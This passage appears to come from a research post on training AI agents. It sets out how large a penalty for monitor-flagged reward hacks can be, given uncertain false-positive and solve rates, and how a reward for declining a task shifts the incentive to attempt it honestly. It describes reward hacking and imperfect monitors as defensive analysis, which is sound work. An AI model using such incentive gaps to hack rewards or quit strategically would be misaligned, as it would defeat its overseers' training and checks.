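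Small samples give only rough estimates of the other two rates. If a reviewer checks 50 legitimate outputs and finds that the monitor flagged none, the true false-positive rate could still be about 6%. At a solve rate of 5%, the largest workable penalty is about 0.8 if the false-positive rate is 6% and about 5 if it is 1%. Solve rates for individual prompts are just as uncertain, since a model that fails all eight of its attempts could still have a solve rate of 31%.

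The reward for opting out matters as much as the penalty. If declining earns $e$ instead of 0, an honest attempt remains the better choice only when

$$P < \frac{(1-f)\,pR - e}{f}$$

In the earlier example, with $R=1$ and both $p$ and $f$ at 5%, the limit on the penalty was 0.95. If a reward ladder gives 0.1 for ending a task neatly without solving it, the limit becomes negative, so quitting earns more than trying even with no penalty. A reward of $-0.05$ for declining raises the limit to 1.95. This allows a penalty above 1.01, which is needed when the monitor catches only half the hacks. However, the negative reward also punishes an agent that stops because its task is impossible.
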